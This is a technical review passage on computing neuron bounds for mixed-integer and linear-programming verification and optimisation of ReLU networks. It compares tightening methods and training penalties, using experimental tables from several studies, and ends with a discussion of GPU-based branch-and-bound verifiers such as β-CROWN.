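A linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle at once. The verifier solves two programs per neuron, one to minimise s and one to maximise it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) states that this approach scales badly with network size and depth. Keeping the binary variables in these programs gives exact bounds, but each program can be nearly as hard to solve as the verification problem.

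| Method | Range found for s | Largest relaxation error | Binary variable needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2.5 to 1.5 | 0.94 | yes |
| Linear bound propagation, best slopes | −2.5 to 0.5 | 0.42 | yes |
| Linear program, big-M | −2.5 to 0.5 | 0.42 | yes |
| Linear program, convex hull of a and b | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0 | no |
| Mixed-integer program | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0 | no |

Several shortcuts make the optimisation-based methods faster. The solver can stop as soon as it has proved that a neuron is stable, because narrower bounds would not change the encoding. It can also stop at a time limit and keep the best bound proved so far, which is valid but may be loose. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is undecided. On one MNIST classifier, this cut the average time to compute bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per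 image, and the average number of nodes stayed at 1.91.

The rolling-horizon method of Zhao and colleagues limits each mixed-integer program to a few consecutive layers. With a window of two layers, the programs for the fourth layer start from the outputs of the second and include only the separate bounds on those outputs, so they leave out any dependencies between the outputs. Longer windows preserve more dependencies but add binary variables to each program.

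### Five methods on 85 MNIST instances

Zhao and colleagues tested these methods on fully connected digit classifiers from the field's annual competition, with three, five or seven layers and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. The benchmark has 90 instances, but the α-CROWN software failed on five, so they excluded those five for every method. Gurobi 10.0.2 then solved the big-M program with each set of bounds. Each run had a 20-minute limit, which included the time spent tightening the bounds.

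Both methods that use mixed-integer programs had a limit of 30 seconds per program and ran on 512 processor threads. "Full" tightening includes all earlier layers in every program. An instance counts as decided if the solver proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Bounds | Unstable neurons | Mean width | Mean root bound | Decided | Tightening | Final solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
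| Interval arithmetic | 633.53 | 2,028.35 | −25,232.25 | 37 | 3.54 s | 708.60 s | 712.14 s |
| CROWN | 301.56 | 96.16 | −1,169.45 | 62 | 3.54 s | 345.89 s | 349.43 s |
| α-CROWN | 269.35 | 53.52 | −577.91 | 61 | 4.93 s | 340.74 s | 345.66 s |
| Full | 102.09 | 12.87 | −0.64 | 79 | 121.20 s | 81.07 s | 202.27 s |
| Rolling horizon | 101.78 | 12.38 | −24.77 | 80 | 90.19 s | 64.66 s | 154.85 s |

Rolling-horizon tightening took 25 times as long as CROWN to compute bounds, but its average total time was less than half of CROWN's, and it decided 18 more instances. It decided three instances that had been difficult for leading complete verifiers. One of these, which no complete verifier in the competition had decided, was decided within five minutes.

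On that instance, Zhao and colleagues also varied the window. A window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as full tightening. Without the early stopping rules, solving the programs for those two layers took more than four hours, and the number of stable neurons changed little.

These times depend on the hardware. If the tightening kept all 512 threads busy, a machine with 32 threads would need up to 16 times as long, or about 24 minutes per instance with the rolling horizon, which would exceed the 20-minute limit before the final solve began.

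### Why the root bounds and solve times disagree

Rolling-horizon tightening had a much worse mean root bound than full tightening (−24.77 compared with −0.64), yet its final solve was 16 seconds shorter on average. The number of unstable neurons explains little of this, because the averages for the two methods differ by 0.31, or about 26 neurons over the whole benchmark.

The rolling horizon stabilised more neurons even though leaving out a layer can only loosen the exact bounds. The likely reason is the 30-second limit. When Gurobi cannot finish a large program, it returns a loose bound, and it may get further on a smaller one in the same time. The experiment used windows of two, three and five layers for the three network sizes. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition of the windows, the two methods therefore solve the same programs except in the last hidden layer of the five- and seven-layer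 networks.

A single outlier with a root bound about 2,050 lower could explain the difference in root bounds. The rolling-horizon programs start from interval bounds, which have a mean root bound of −25,232, so an instance on which many programs made little progress could produce such an outlier. Zhao and colleagues do not give root bounds for individual instances, so their data cannot confirm this.

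Time limits probably explain most of the difference in solve time. Over 85 instances, the final solves took 6,891 seconds in total after full tightening and 5,496 seconds after rolling-horizon tightening, a difference of 1,395 seconds, or about 16 seconds per instance. Full tightening had six time-outs and the rolling horizon had five. One run can last almost 1,200 seconds, so a single instance may account for up to almost 1,200 of the 1,395 seconds.

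α-CROWN decided 61 instances and CROWN decided 62, even though α-CROWN's mean root bound was half as far from zero and it left 32 fewer unstable neurons. The lower neuron count can't explain the loss, and the extra 1.4 seconds of tightening could explain it only if an instance was within a second or two of the time limit. A mean root bound of −578 also provides little evidence about the instances near the threshold.

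The number of decided instances also doesn't show differences in speed. If each time-out counts as 1,200 seconds, the decided instances took an average of about 34 seconds with CROWN and 10 seconds with α-CROWN. If CROWN's extra instance took nearly 1,200 seconds, its other 61 averaged about 15 seconds. α-CROWN may therefore have been faster on most instances but timed out on one that CROWN decided just before the limit. Changing the constants also changes Gurobi's branching, so a difference of one instance in a single set of runs is weak evidence either way.

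The same calculation gives about 126 seconds per decided instance for full tightening and 90 seconds for the rolling horizon, close to their average tightening times. Once these methods had computed the bounds, the final solve was usually short. This matches Zhao and colleagues' finding that the fast methods decide more instances at first, but the mixed-integer methods later overtake them.

### How the best method depends on network size

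An earlier study, *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), found a similar crossover as networks grew. It minimised the output of one network while holding the output of another fixed. Each row of the table covers five such problems, with a combined limit of 600 seconds for tightening the bounds and solving. Each mixed-integer program used to compute a bound had a limit of one second.

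| ReLUs in the two networks | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.48 s | 0.60 s | 4.01 s |
| 140 | 3.58 s | 2.05 s | 8.93 s |
| 220 | 204.3 s (4 solved) | 140.1 s (4 solved) | 108.8 s |
| 320 | 433.3 s (2 solved) | 301.0 s (3 solved) | 273.9 s |

The solver finished all five problems wherever the table gives no count. With 140 ReLUs, mixed-integer tightening reduced the final solve from 3.5 to 1.2 seconds, but the tightening took 7.7 seconds. With 220 ReLUs, the tightening took 96 seconds and saved 191 seconds.

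Badilla and colleagues varied depth and width separately. To measure the cost of computing bounds, they trained 96 MNIST classifiers, covering four architectures, two kinds of regularisation at three strengths, and four levels of pruning. They compared three kinds of bounds:

- **Strong:** two mixed-integer programs per neuron, with a one-hour limit on each.
- **Weak:** the same programs with the binary variables relaxed.
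- **Naive:** a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same bound, calculated from the largest bound in the previous layer and the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron. This is even looser than interval arithmetic.

Weak bounds took much less time to compute than strong ones and were usually close to them, although the difference grew with depth. Stronger regularisation and heavier pruning especially reduced the time needed to compute strong bounds.

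For the verification test, Badilla and colleagues chose one network of each architecture and one image of each digit, which gave ten instances for each combination of architecture and bounds. Gurobi had an hour to maximise a rival label's advantage when each pixel could change by up to 0.18. It solved the most instances to optimality with strong bounds, followed by weak and then naive bounds. Weak bounds did better overall on the number of runs that came within 1% of optimality.

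Naive, weak and strong bounds all reached the 1% mark on the shallower networks. On the network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons, weak bounds did better than strong ones. Strong bounds did best on the deepest networks, which fits the finding that weak bounds deteriorate from layer to layer. Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in a network's first layers, weak bounds in the middle and strong bounds in the deepest layers.

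The result for the wide network is hard to attribute to the time spent tightening bounds, because the verification times exclude it. It is also hard to attribute to a looser relaxation, because strong bounds should give a relaxation at least as tight as weak ones. The most plausible explanation is that slightly different constants changed Gurobi's cuts, branching or search for good solutions. With only ten images per architecture, a few such changes could reverse a ranking.

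### Keeping only selected binary variables

Liao and colleagues compute a neuron's bounds with a mixed-integer program that keeps binary variables for a small selection of the earlier ReLUs and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. They work through the network layer by layer, so each program can use the bounds already computed for earlier layers. Having fewer binary variables reduces the amount of branching a program can require, but a poor selection leaves the bounds loose.

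To choose which ReLUs to make exact, Liao and colleagues first solve the linear relaxation for the target neuron. In its solution, some ReLUs have outputs above their true values. They score each ReLU in the previous layer by multiplying this excess by the weight that connects the ReLU to the target. To score ReLUs further back, they estimate how correcting the output would affect the layers in between. They proved that the score is never smaller than the actual improvement from making that ReLU exact, so a ReLU with a score of zero can safely stay relaxed.

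However, the score can be too high. In the example with s = a + b − 2.5, one solution of the relaxation has the input (1, 0), with a and b both at 1.5 instead of 1. Each neuron scores 0.5, but the upper bound on s stays at 0.5 if only one of them is made exact, and falls to −0.5 if both are.

To reach the same accuracy on one image for a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, this selection needed about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier rule based on weights and bound widths, and about half as many as scores adapted from verifiers' branching rules.

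Liao and colleagues then compared partial programs with a full mixed-integer program stopped at time limits of up to 2,000 seconds. They used the same hidden-layer bounds for both and measured the distance to threshold for only one output on one image, the output furthest from verification. The partial programs gave better bounds at every limit and reached them more than ten times faster. The full program would eventually give the exact answer, but it has too many binary variables for Gurobi to resolve in that time.

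The complete method, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then applies partial programs to the undecided images. For the fully connected networks, it keeps 48 binary variables for each bound in the second hidden layer, fewer in deeper layers, and 14 to 17 for the output. Refined β-CROWN computes exact bounds for some early neurons with full mixed-integer programs and then runs its own branch and bound. The table gives the percentage of images left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets.

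| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | did not scale | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20% (373 s) | did not scale | 11% (417 s) |

On the smallest network, Hybrid MILP certified about 77% of the images in 46 seconds each, whereas a full mixed-integer program certified 40% with a limit of 10,000 seconds. Solving many small partial programs to compute the bounds was far more effective than giving one large program more time. For a network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN decided every image within about two seconds, so no images were left for the partial programs.

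### Neural network controllers

Bounds matter even more when a problem contains several copies of the same network. To predict a system's movement four time steps ahead, Sosnin and Tsay needed four copies of its neural network controller in sequence, so even a shallow network became a deep problem. Under a good controller, the range of possible states should shrink over time. In their experiments, only the exact bounds shrank, while the errors of every other method grew with each step.

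The table covers 100 controllers, each with six layers of 10 neurons. For each controller, Gurobi computed how far the system could move in one direction, with a time limit of one hour. The solve times are averages over the problems that Gurobi solved with every method. The last two columns give the total time for one direction and for ten directions, with the tightening time counted once in each total.

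| Bounds | Relative gap | Tightening | Solve | Solved | Total, one direction | Total, ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 | 996 s | 9,963 s |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.35 s | 933 s | 73 | 935 s | 9,335 s |
| Mixed-integer, one layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.65 s | 809 s | 76 | 811 s | 8,092 s |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 | 637 s | 5,783 s |
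| Linear programs, big-M | 5,016% | 9 s | 423 s | 86 | 433 s | 4,241 s |
| Linear programs, two partitions | 4,168% | 38 s | 345 s | 86 | 383 s | 3,487 s |
| Linear programs, four partitions | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 | 357 s | 2,801 s |
| Mixed-integer, all earlier layers | 40% | 1,126 s | 6 s | 100 | 1,132 s | 1,183 s |

Whenever the average gap shrank, the average solve time did too. The six-second final solve is less impressive than it looks, because the exact bounds already describe the smallest box that contains all reachable states and the solve only adds a limit in another direction.

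The benefit was smaller when Sosnin and Tsay computed the largest difference between a six-layer network and the conventional controller it imitates. Exact bounds made the range of the network's output 83% narrower than interval arithmetic did, but reduced the average solve time by only 29%, from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Sosnin and Tsay attribute much of the difficulty to the constraints that describe the conventional controller, which the network's bounds do not affect.

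Results for networks with a single layer of 60 neurons give some idea of the variation between runs. On this second task, α-CROWN and linear programs with the big-M encoding produced the same average output width, 30.35, but the average solve time was 2,729 seconds with α-CROWN and 1,795 seconds with the linear programs. α-CROWN still led to more solved problems, 25 compared with 23. The bounds on individual neurons may have differed, but a 52% difference in time at equal average width suggests caution about small differences between methods.

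### Tightening the relaxation and removing binary variables

These experiments cannot show how much of the speed-up comes from a tighter relaxation, because narrower bounds also remove binary variables. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, moving from CROWN to full tightening brought the mean root bound close to zero and eliminated about 200 unstable neurons per instance. Zhou and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that each ReLU that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of activation patterns. A solver could therefore become faster even if the root bound stayed the same.

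Tjeng and colleagues partly separated the two effects by returning to the older encoding, which uses one symmetric constant per neuron, the larger of −l and u. This loosens the relaxation of an unstable neuron, but the neuron stays unstable. With bounds of −0.1 and 3.9, for example, the largest error rises from 0.0975 to 1.95. The average number of nodes rose from 1.91 to 1,279, and the average solve time from 0.08 to 133 seconds. But looser constants in one layer also loosen the bounds in the next, where more neurons may become unstable, so the number of binary variables could have changed too.

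A cleaner test would compute tight bounds once and use them to fix the same stable neurons in two programs. For the remaining neurons, one program would keep the tight constants and the other would use loose ones. Both programs would start with the same binary variables, so any difference in solve time would come from the relaxation. None of these studies included that test, although Tsay addresses the question differently, by training networks with different gaps and numbers of unstable neurons.

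### Spreading the cost over many properties

A set of bounds remains valid for every property of the same network on the same input region. If method A takes S_A seconds to compute bounds and then T_A seconds per property, and a tighter method B takes S_B and T_B, B is faster in total once the number of properties exceeds

(S_B − S_A) / (T_A − T_B).

This assumes that B takes longer to compute bounds but less time per property. For the six-layer controllers, exact tightening is the slowest method for one direction, but it is faster than linear programs with four partitions from the fourth direction onwards. For the single-layer controllers, big-M linear programs are fastest for one direction, linear programs with two partitions for two to six, those with four partitions for seven to 18, and exact bounds for 19 or more. The six-layer averages cover only problems that every method solved, so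 they leave out the hardest cases, on which tight bounds probably help most.

The 2019 study of networks in optimisation gives a more extreme example from an oil field, where ten networks predicted flows and pressures. Computing exact bounds for the two larger networks took an average of 5,080 seconds per network. Gurobi then found the best production plan in five seconds, whereas with interval or linear-program bounds it could not finish within an hour. An operator who solves the problem repeatedly with small changes could make up the time spent computing the bounds, provided the changes do not invalidate them.

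Robustness tests offer fewer chances to reuse bounds. All rival labels of one image can share them, but a different image has a different input region. Tjeng and colleagues tried computing bounds that would be valid for every possible image. Computing these shared bounds took 3,593 seconds, and each image then took another 57.96 seconds on average. Computing separate bounds for an image and then solving took only 3.52 seconds. The shared bounds were so much looser that reusing them would always be slower, however many images the verifier processed.

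Bounds tailored to one property can be even tighter. When looking for a counterexample, a verifier may assume that the margin is negative and use this to narrow the bounds in earlier layers. In the 2019 study, fixing the output of small random networks at zero tightened the exact bounds by about 24% on average, but the bounds from linear programs by only about 1%. The verifier cannot reuse such bounds for another property, so they must save at least as much time on that one property as they take to compute.

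## Experiments that train networks to have tighter relaxations

Narrower bounds on a fixed network both shrink the relaxation gap and remove binary variables, so it is hard to tell which change speeds up the solver. Training can partly separate these effects, because a penalty in the loss can target the number of unstable neurons, the width of their bounds or the gap itself. But each trained network computes a different function, so the true minimum changes along with the relaxation.

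### A penalty on unstable neurons

This line of work began with Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, who wanted classifiers that were both robust and quick to verify. The product of the signs of a neuron's pre-activation bounds, l and u, would be an exact test of stability, but it is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. They therefore penalised a smooth substitute, which they named RS loss:

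−tanh(1 + u·l), summed over the hidden neurons.

This is close to −1 for a neuron that is stable by a wide margin and close to 1 for one whose lower bound is far below zero and whose upper bound is far above it. Training uses interval arithmetic to compute the bounds because it is fast and differentiable. It may label a stable neuron as unstable, but it never labels an unstable one as stable.

The next table shows the results as Xiao and colleagues added one training technique after another to an MNIST classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. They used the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.

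| Training | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time | Images proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 1,517.9 | 2,970 s | 19.00% | 99.17% |
| + L1 regularisation | 505.3 | 21.99 s | 82.17% | 99.00% |
| + small weights removed | 502.7 | 11.71 s | 89.13% | 98.99% |
| + rarely switching ReLUs removed | 278.2 | 6.43 s | 91.58% | 98.94% |
| + RS loss | 101.0 | 0.49 s | 94.33% | 98.68% |

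The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of one hour each, and the other rows cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds. RS loss made verification 13 times faster in this setting, 4 to 8 times faster for larger changes on MNIST, and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

The number of unstable neurons does not explain all of these differences. Removing weights smaller than 0.001 nearly halved the solve time but left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, probably because sparser constraints make each linear program quicker to solve. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, one network trained with RS loss had 179 unstable neurons and took 6.43 seconds per image, while a network of the same design trained without it had 161 and took 11.80 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also observed that some images took a long time despite having few binary variables. They did not publish root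 bounds, so we cannot tell from their data how much of the speed-up came from a tighter relaxation.

### Three penalties for three properties

Tsay designed separate penalties for the properties that RS loss combines. In each formula, l and u are bounds from interval arithmetic over the whole input region.

- **Bound width:** the average of u − l over all hidden neurons.
- **Distance to stability:** the average of min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0)) over all hidden neurons.
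- **LP gap:** the average pointwise gap between the network's output f(x) and the relaxation's lowest output V(x), over a sample of training points.

Training software can differentiate the first two automatically, since interval arithmetic consists of multiplications, additions and maxima. The third requires solving a linear program for every sampled point. Tsay found that sampling one point per training step could be enough.

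To reduce the LP gap, training needs to know how V(x) responds to each weight and bias. A linear programming solver already computes this in its dual variables. The dual variable of a constraint is the rate at which the optimal value changes when the constraint's right-hand side changes. Each neuron j has a constraint that sets its pre-activation value equal to its weighted inputs plus its bias, so if ν is the dual variable of that constraint:

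- the derivative of V with respect to the neuron's bias is ν
- the derivative of V with respect to the weight from an earlier neuron k is ν times the output of k in the relaxation's solution

Subtracting these derivatives from the ordinary derivatives of f gives the gradient of the gap.

For example, take a single neuron with bounds −1 and 3, a network output of 2 − y and an input at which s = −0.5. The neuron's true output y is 0, but the relaxation allows y to be as large as 0.375, so f is 2, V is 1.625 and the gap is 0.375. Raising the bias by 0.01 raises the relaxed y by 0.0075 and lowers V by the same amount, so ν is −0.75. f does not change, because the neuron is inactive. The derivative of the gap is therefore 0.75, and gradient descent lowers the bias, which moves s towards −1, where the gap is zero. At s = 0.5 the derivative is −0.25, so training raises the bias and moves s towards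 3.

The calculation treats l and u as constants. It moves pre-activation values at the training points away from zero but has no term that pushes a bound across zero. The gap can also vanish while a neuron stays unstable. For example, if the network's output were 2 + y, the relaxation would minimise it by choosing the smallest permitted y, which is the true ReLU output.

The network's weights affect the bounds, which in turn affect V. Tsay shows that adding the width penalty approximates the missing part of the gradient that comes from this dependence, using the same coefficient for every neuron instead of the exact dual variables. This is the argument for combining the two penalties.

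### Results on three test functions

The networks approximate three standard two-input test functions, called Himmelblau, Peaks and Ackley. They have two, three or five hidden layers of 25 neurons each. Tsay trained them on 100,000 to 150,000 samples, keeping 30% of the data for testing, and gave each penalty a weight of 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. Gurobi 13.0.1 then searched for each network's exact minimum on eight processor cores, with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

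The table gives averages over several training runs for the five-layer networks at the lowest penalty weight. At this weight, the networks trained with each penalty had an average test error 10% to 22% below that of the unpenalised networks, so the faster solves did not come from a poorer fit.

| Function | Penalty | Unstable neurons | LP gap | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau | none | 125.0 | 350.81 | over 2,321,554 | over 1,800 s |
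| | bound width | 79.2 | 0.24 | 1,280 | 1.73 s |
| | distance to stability | 88.4 | 0.54 | 9,531 | 8.06 s |
| | LP gap | 125.0 | 0.01 | 693,029 | 582.14 s |
| | width and LP gap | 77.2 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.60 s |
| Peaks | none | 124.9 | 232.06 | over 2,337,016 | over 1,800 s |
| | bound width | 91.6 | 0.39 | 990 | 2.11 s |
| | distance to stability | 92.7 | 0.88 | 2,406 | 4.11 s |
| | LP gap | 124.9 | 0.00 | 51,325 | 70.36 s |
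| | width and LP gap | 90.3 | 0.00 | 189 | 0.60 s |
| Ackley | none | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 2,558,663 | over 1,800 s |
| | bound width | 99.3 | 8.54 | 486,829 | 470.16 s |
| | distance to stability | 101.2 | 12.68 | 357,570 | 492.44 s |
| | LP gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592.19 s |
| | width and LP gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2,772 | 2.53 s |

Training with the LP-gap penalty alone almost eliminated the gap but left practically every neuron unstable, and Gurobi still visited between 51,325 and 693,029 nodes. On Himmelblau and Peaks, the networks trained for narrow bounds or stability had larger gaps but took far less time to solve, and the slowest of the penalised networks had some of the smallest gaps.

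The gap affects solve time even when the number of unstable neurons stays about the same. On Ackley, the width penalty alone left 99.3 unstable neurons and a gap of 8.54. Adding the LP-gap penalty left 99.8 unstable neurons but removed the gap, and solve time fell from 470 seconds to 2.53 seconds. On the other two functions, where the width penalty had already reduced the gap to below 0.4, adding the LP-gap penalty made the solve about three times faster.

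Closing the gap was enough by itself to cut solve times for shallower networks. The three-layer networks trained with the LP-gap penalty kept all or nearly all of their 75 unstable neurons, yet their average solve times fell from 244, 117 and 463 seconds to 1.07, 0.39 and 1.71 seconds. Only five-layer networks needed heavy branching despite a near-zero gap.

RS loss, which Tsay included for comparison, had little effect. The five-layer Himmelblau and Ackley networks still reached the time limit at every penalty weight, and at least 120 of their 125 neurons stayed unstable. This is probably because the tanh function flattens as bounds widen. For bounds of −2 and 2, the penalty's gradient with respect to u·l is only about 1% of its maximum, and for much wider bounds it is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues computed bounds for small boxes around individual images, while these networks need bounds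 for the entire input region, which tend to be wider.

### Which gap the tables report

Training penalises the pointwise gap, but the gap in the results, which Tsay labels only as the mean LP relaxation gap, is almost certainly the whole-region gap. An average pointwise gap of 0.00 would require the network to match the convex function V almost exactly. A network that fits the Peaks function well cannot be convex, because Peaks has several hills and valleys.

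On this reading, Gurobi had almost the final lower bound before it branched, which leaves two explanations for the long searches. The first is that Gurobi may have lacked a solution whose value matched the bound. In the one-input network described earlier, with output 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the relaxation gives the correct minimum of 0.5 at every input. If the linear program returns x = 0, the solver has an exact bound, but the network's output there is 1.5. The solver must still find an input at either end of the interval, where the output is 0.5.

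Alternatively, rounding may hide a gap that Gurobi still had to close. By default, Gurobi stops when the MIP gap is at most 0.01%. If the minimum is −1, a gap of 0.004 appears as 0.00 in the table but is 40 times the tolerance. The published averages cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a record of the bound and the best solution over time would.

Neither explanation applies to most true properties in verification. If the gap is 0.01, the root bound proves any property whose minimum margin is above 0.01, no matter how many neurons are unstable. The verifier could still branch heavily on true properties that hold by less than the gap, and on false properties while it looks for a counterexample. The result is therefore stronger evidence about finding exact minima than about proving robustness.

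### Networks with the same gap but different trees

Even together, the gap and the number of unstable neurons do not determine the size of the search tree. On the five-layer Ackley networks, raising the weight of the LP-gap penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced the average number of nodes from 601,896 to 1,834. On a five-input version of Ackley, the same change increased the average number of nodes from 13,136 to 614,044 and the solve time from 8 to 224 seconds. About 125 neurons stayed unstable in every case, and the gap was already near zero at the lowest weight.

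*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer et al., 2026) proposes another factor, the number of linear regions. A linear region is a part of the input space in which every neuron keeps the same state, so each region corresponds to one feasible 0/1 pattern. Two networks with 125 unstable neurons each can have very different numbers of regions. The paper's method reduces the number of regions in a trained network by stabilising neurons that rarely switch and merging neurons that switch together. On a chemical process design problem containing three networks, this cut solve time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference. The method also removes neurons and binary variables, so the experiment does not show how much of the speedup came from having fewer regions.

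Other ways of simplifying a network have the same difficulty, because they change several properties at once. In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), L1 regularisation reduced the big-M constants, the number of unstable neurons and the number of linear regions. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* reports speed-ups of one to four orders of magnitude from removing weights or neurons, in a study of more than 1,000 networks. It attributes the speed-ups to a combination of smaller programs, fewer binary variables and tighter bounds.

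### A facility location problem

Tsay also tested the penalties on a problem in which Gurobi chooses which of 50 or 75 facilities to open, and a network predicts the distribution of the resulting costs. The gap here is that of the complete optimisation problem. The rows below compare networks trained without a penalty and with the strongest LP-gap penalty, for 75 facilities. The last column is the network's prediction loss on test data, multiplied by 100.

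| Hidden layers | Penalty | Unstable neurons | LP gap | Nodes | Time | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 50.0 | 76,961 | 9,061 | 4.64 s | 2.53 |
| 2 | LP gap | 49.5 | 363 | 11,305 | 1.91 s | 2.60 |
| 3 | none | 75.0 | 332,697 | 13,755 | 20.16 s | 2.49 |
| 3 | LP gap | 74.9 | 1,112 | 29,829 | 8.05 s | 2.65 |

The gap shrank more than 200-fold, but the search tree grew by a quarter in the two-layer networks and more than doubled in the three-layer ones. Total time still fell by about 60%, because the average time per node fell even more. These averages include time spent on presolve and root cuts, and Gurobi may have spent less time on cuts when the relaxation was already tight. Some of the branching is on which facilities to open, and would remain even if every neuron were stable.

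The width penalty worked much better on the deepest networks. For 50 facilities and five hidden layers, its strongest setting reduced the number of unstable neurons from 125 to 18.9, the gap from about 2.5 million to 756, and the average time from 702 to 0.19 seconds. Prediction loss also fell from 3.06 to 2.86.

### Accuracy and changes to the problem

A strong enough penalty can make any network easy to solve by ruining its predictions. On the same facility problem, the strongest L1 regularisation cut the three-layer networks' solve time to 0.03 seconds, but their output had become nearly constant and their prediction loss was ten times that of the unpenalised networks. On the test functions, the strongest LP-gap penalty multiplied the average test error of the five-layer networks by 33, so the fast solves at that setting are weak evidence about relaxations. At its lowest weight, the LP-gap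 penalty also made training the five-layer networks about 11 times slower, although this slowdown occurs only once per network.

Penalties can change a classifier's robustness as well as the time needed to verify it. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, RS loss raised the share of images that Xiao and colleagues could prove robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. However, test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The network trained with RS loss may also have been less robust, because counterexamples ruled out robustness for all but 22.74% of images, compared with all but 33.46% without RS loss.

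A network can also take less time to verify because many of the properties being checked are false. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), classifiers trained to keep each neuron's state consistent generally had more stable neurons and shorter verification times. In one MNIST setting, more than half the neurons were stable with this method and almost none with the other methods, but a network trained with one of the other methods took less time because the verifier quickly found counterexamples to many of its properties.

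Retraining also cannot help when the network to be verified is already in use. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises this objection and instead leaves the network unchanged, looking during the search for neurons that become stable within parts of the input region.

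## Evidence from verifiers with their own branch and bound

The experiments so far mostly used general mixed-integer solvers, which solve a linear program at every node. The leading verifiers instead run their own branch and bound and use linear bound propagation at each node. Researchers have since added tighter relaxations to these verifiers. Their results help to show whether tighter relaxations still reduce solve time when a node takes milliseconds or less.

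### Why verifiers stopped solving linear programs

A linear programming solver usually runs on a CPU and takes a long sequence of steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process thousands of nodes at once. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that a GPU verifier would lose this advantage if it had to wait for a CPU to solve a linear program at each node.

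For large networks, solving even one linear program can take too long. On image classifiers with 5.4 million to more than 30 million parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that CPLEX, a commercial solver, could not solve the root relaxation within 200 seconds, so its search never began.

Bound propagation matches the LP relaxation only if the verifier fully optimises its slopes and other parameters. A verifier usually stops sooner, since any permitted values give a valid bound. In tests on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, Zhou and colleagues allowed 20 optimisation steps.

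### How β-CROWN uses branching decisions

Simple bound propagation minimises a linear function over the whole input box, even at nodes whose splits rule out part of the box. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) corrects for this by adding one multiplier per split.

A network that Zhou and colleagues use to explain Clip-and-Verify shows the effect. The input x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and two hidden neurons have the pre-activation values

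- s₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6
- s₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

Let the margin be 2 + max(0, s₁) − max(0, s₂), where the constant 2 is added to their example. The true minimum is 1, so the property holds. Over the box, s₂ ranges from −13 to 5, so the relaxation lets the second neuron's output reach 5(s₂ + 13)/18.

In the branch where the first neuron is inactive, the margin is at least

g(x) = 2 − 5(s₂ + 13)/18.

The minimum of g over the box is −3, at the input (2, −2). But s₁ is 22 there, so this input is not in the branch.

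β-CROWN minimises g(x) + β·s₁ instead, with β at least 0. Inside the branch s₁ is never positive, so the extra term cannot raise the value and the minimum over the box is still a valid lower bound. Outside the branch s₁ is positive, so the term acts as a penalty. With β = 25/18, the bound rises from −3 to about −0.78, the highest that any β can achieve here. When there are many splits, β-CROWN adjusts all their multipliers together.

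The bound is still negative, although the true margin is 2 throughout this branch. The remaining error comes from the constants −13 and 5. Within the branch, s₂ never exceeds −3, so the second neuron is always inactive. But Zhou and colleagues explain that existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds only once, at the root, because recomputing them at every node would take too long.

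### Node cost and node count

On a CIFAR-10 classifier called CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN visited an average of 63,810 nodes for the images that it verified by branching. Each run was limited to 200 seconds, so β-CROWN spent at most about 3 milliseconds per node on average. Gurobi took 3 seconds to solve the big-M relaxation at the root node alone for Anderson and colleagues' larger network. Gurobi solves later nodes faster because it can start from the parent node's solution, but β-CROWN is still likely to be much faster per node.

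Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison while developing Clip-and-Verify. They replaced their GPU method for tightening neurons' bounds with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten simplex iterations. Each round took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi and 0.0028 seconds with the GPU method. The average errors were similar, at 0.0007 for Gurobi and 0.00085 for the GPU method. If this step accounted for all the time at a node, Gurobi would have to make the tree about 880 times smaller to match the GPU method's total solve time. In the equal-gain model, that means removing almost ten layers of the tree.

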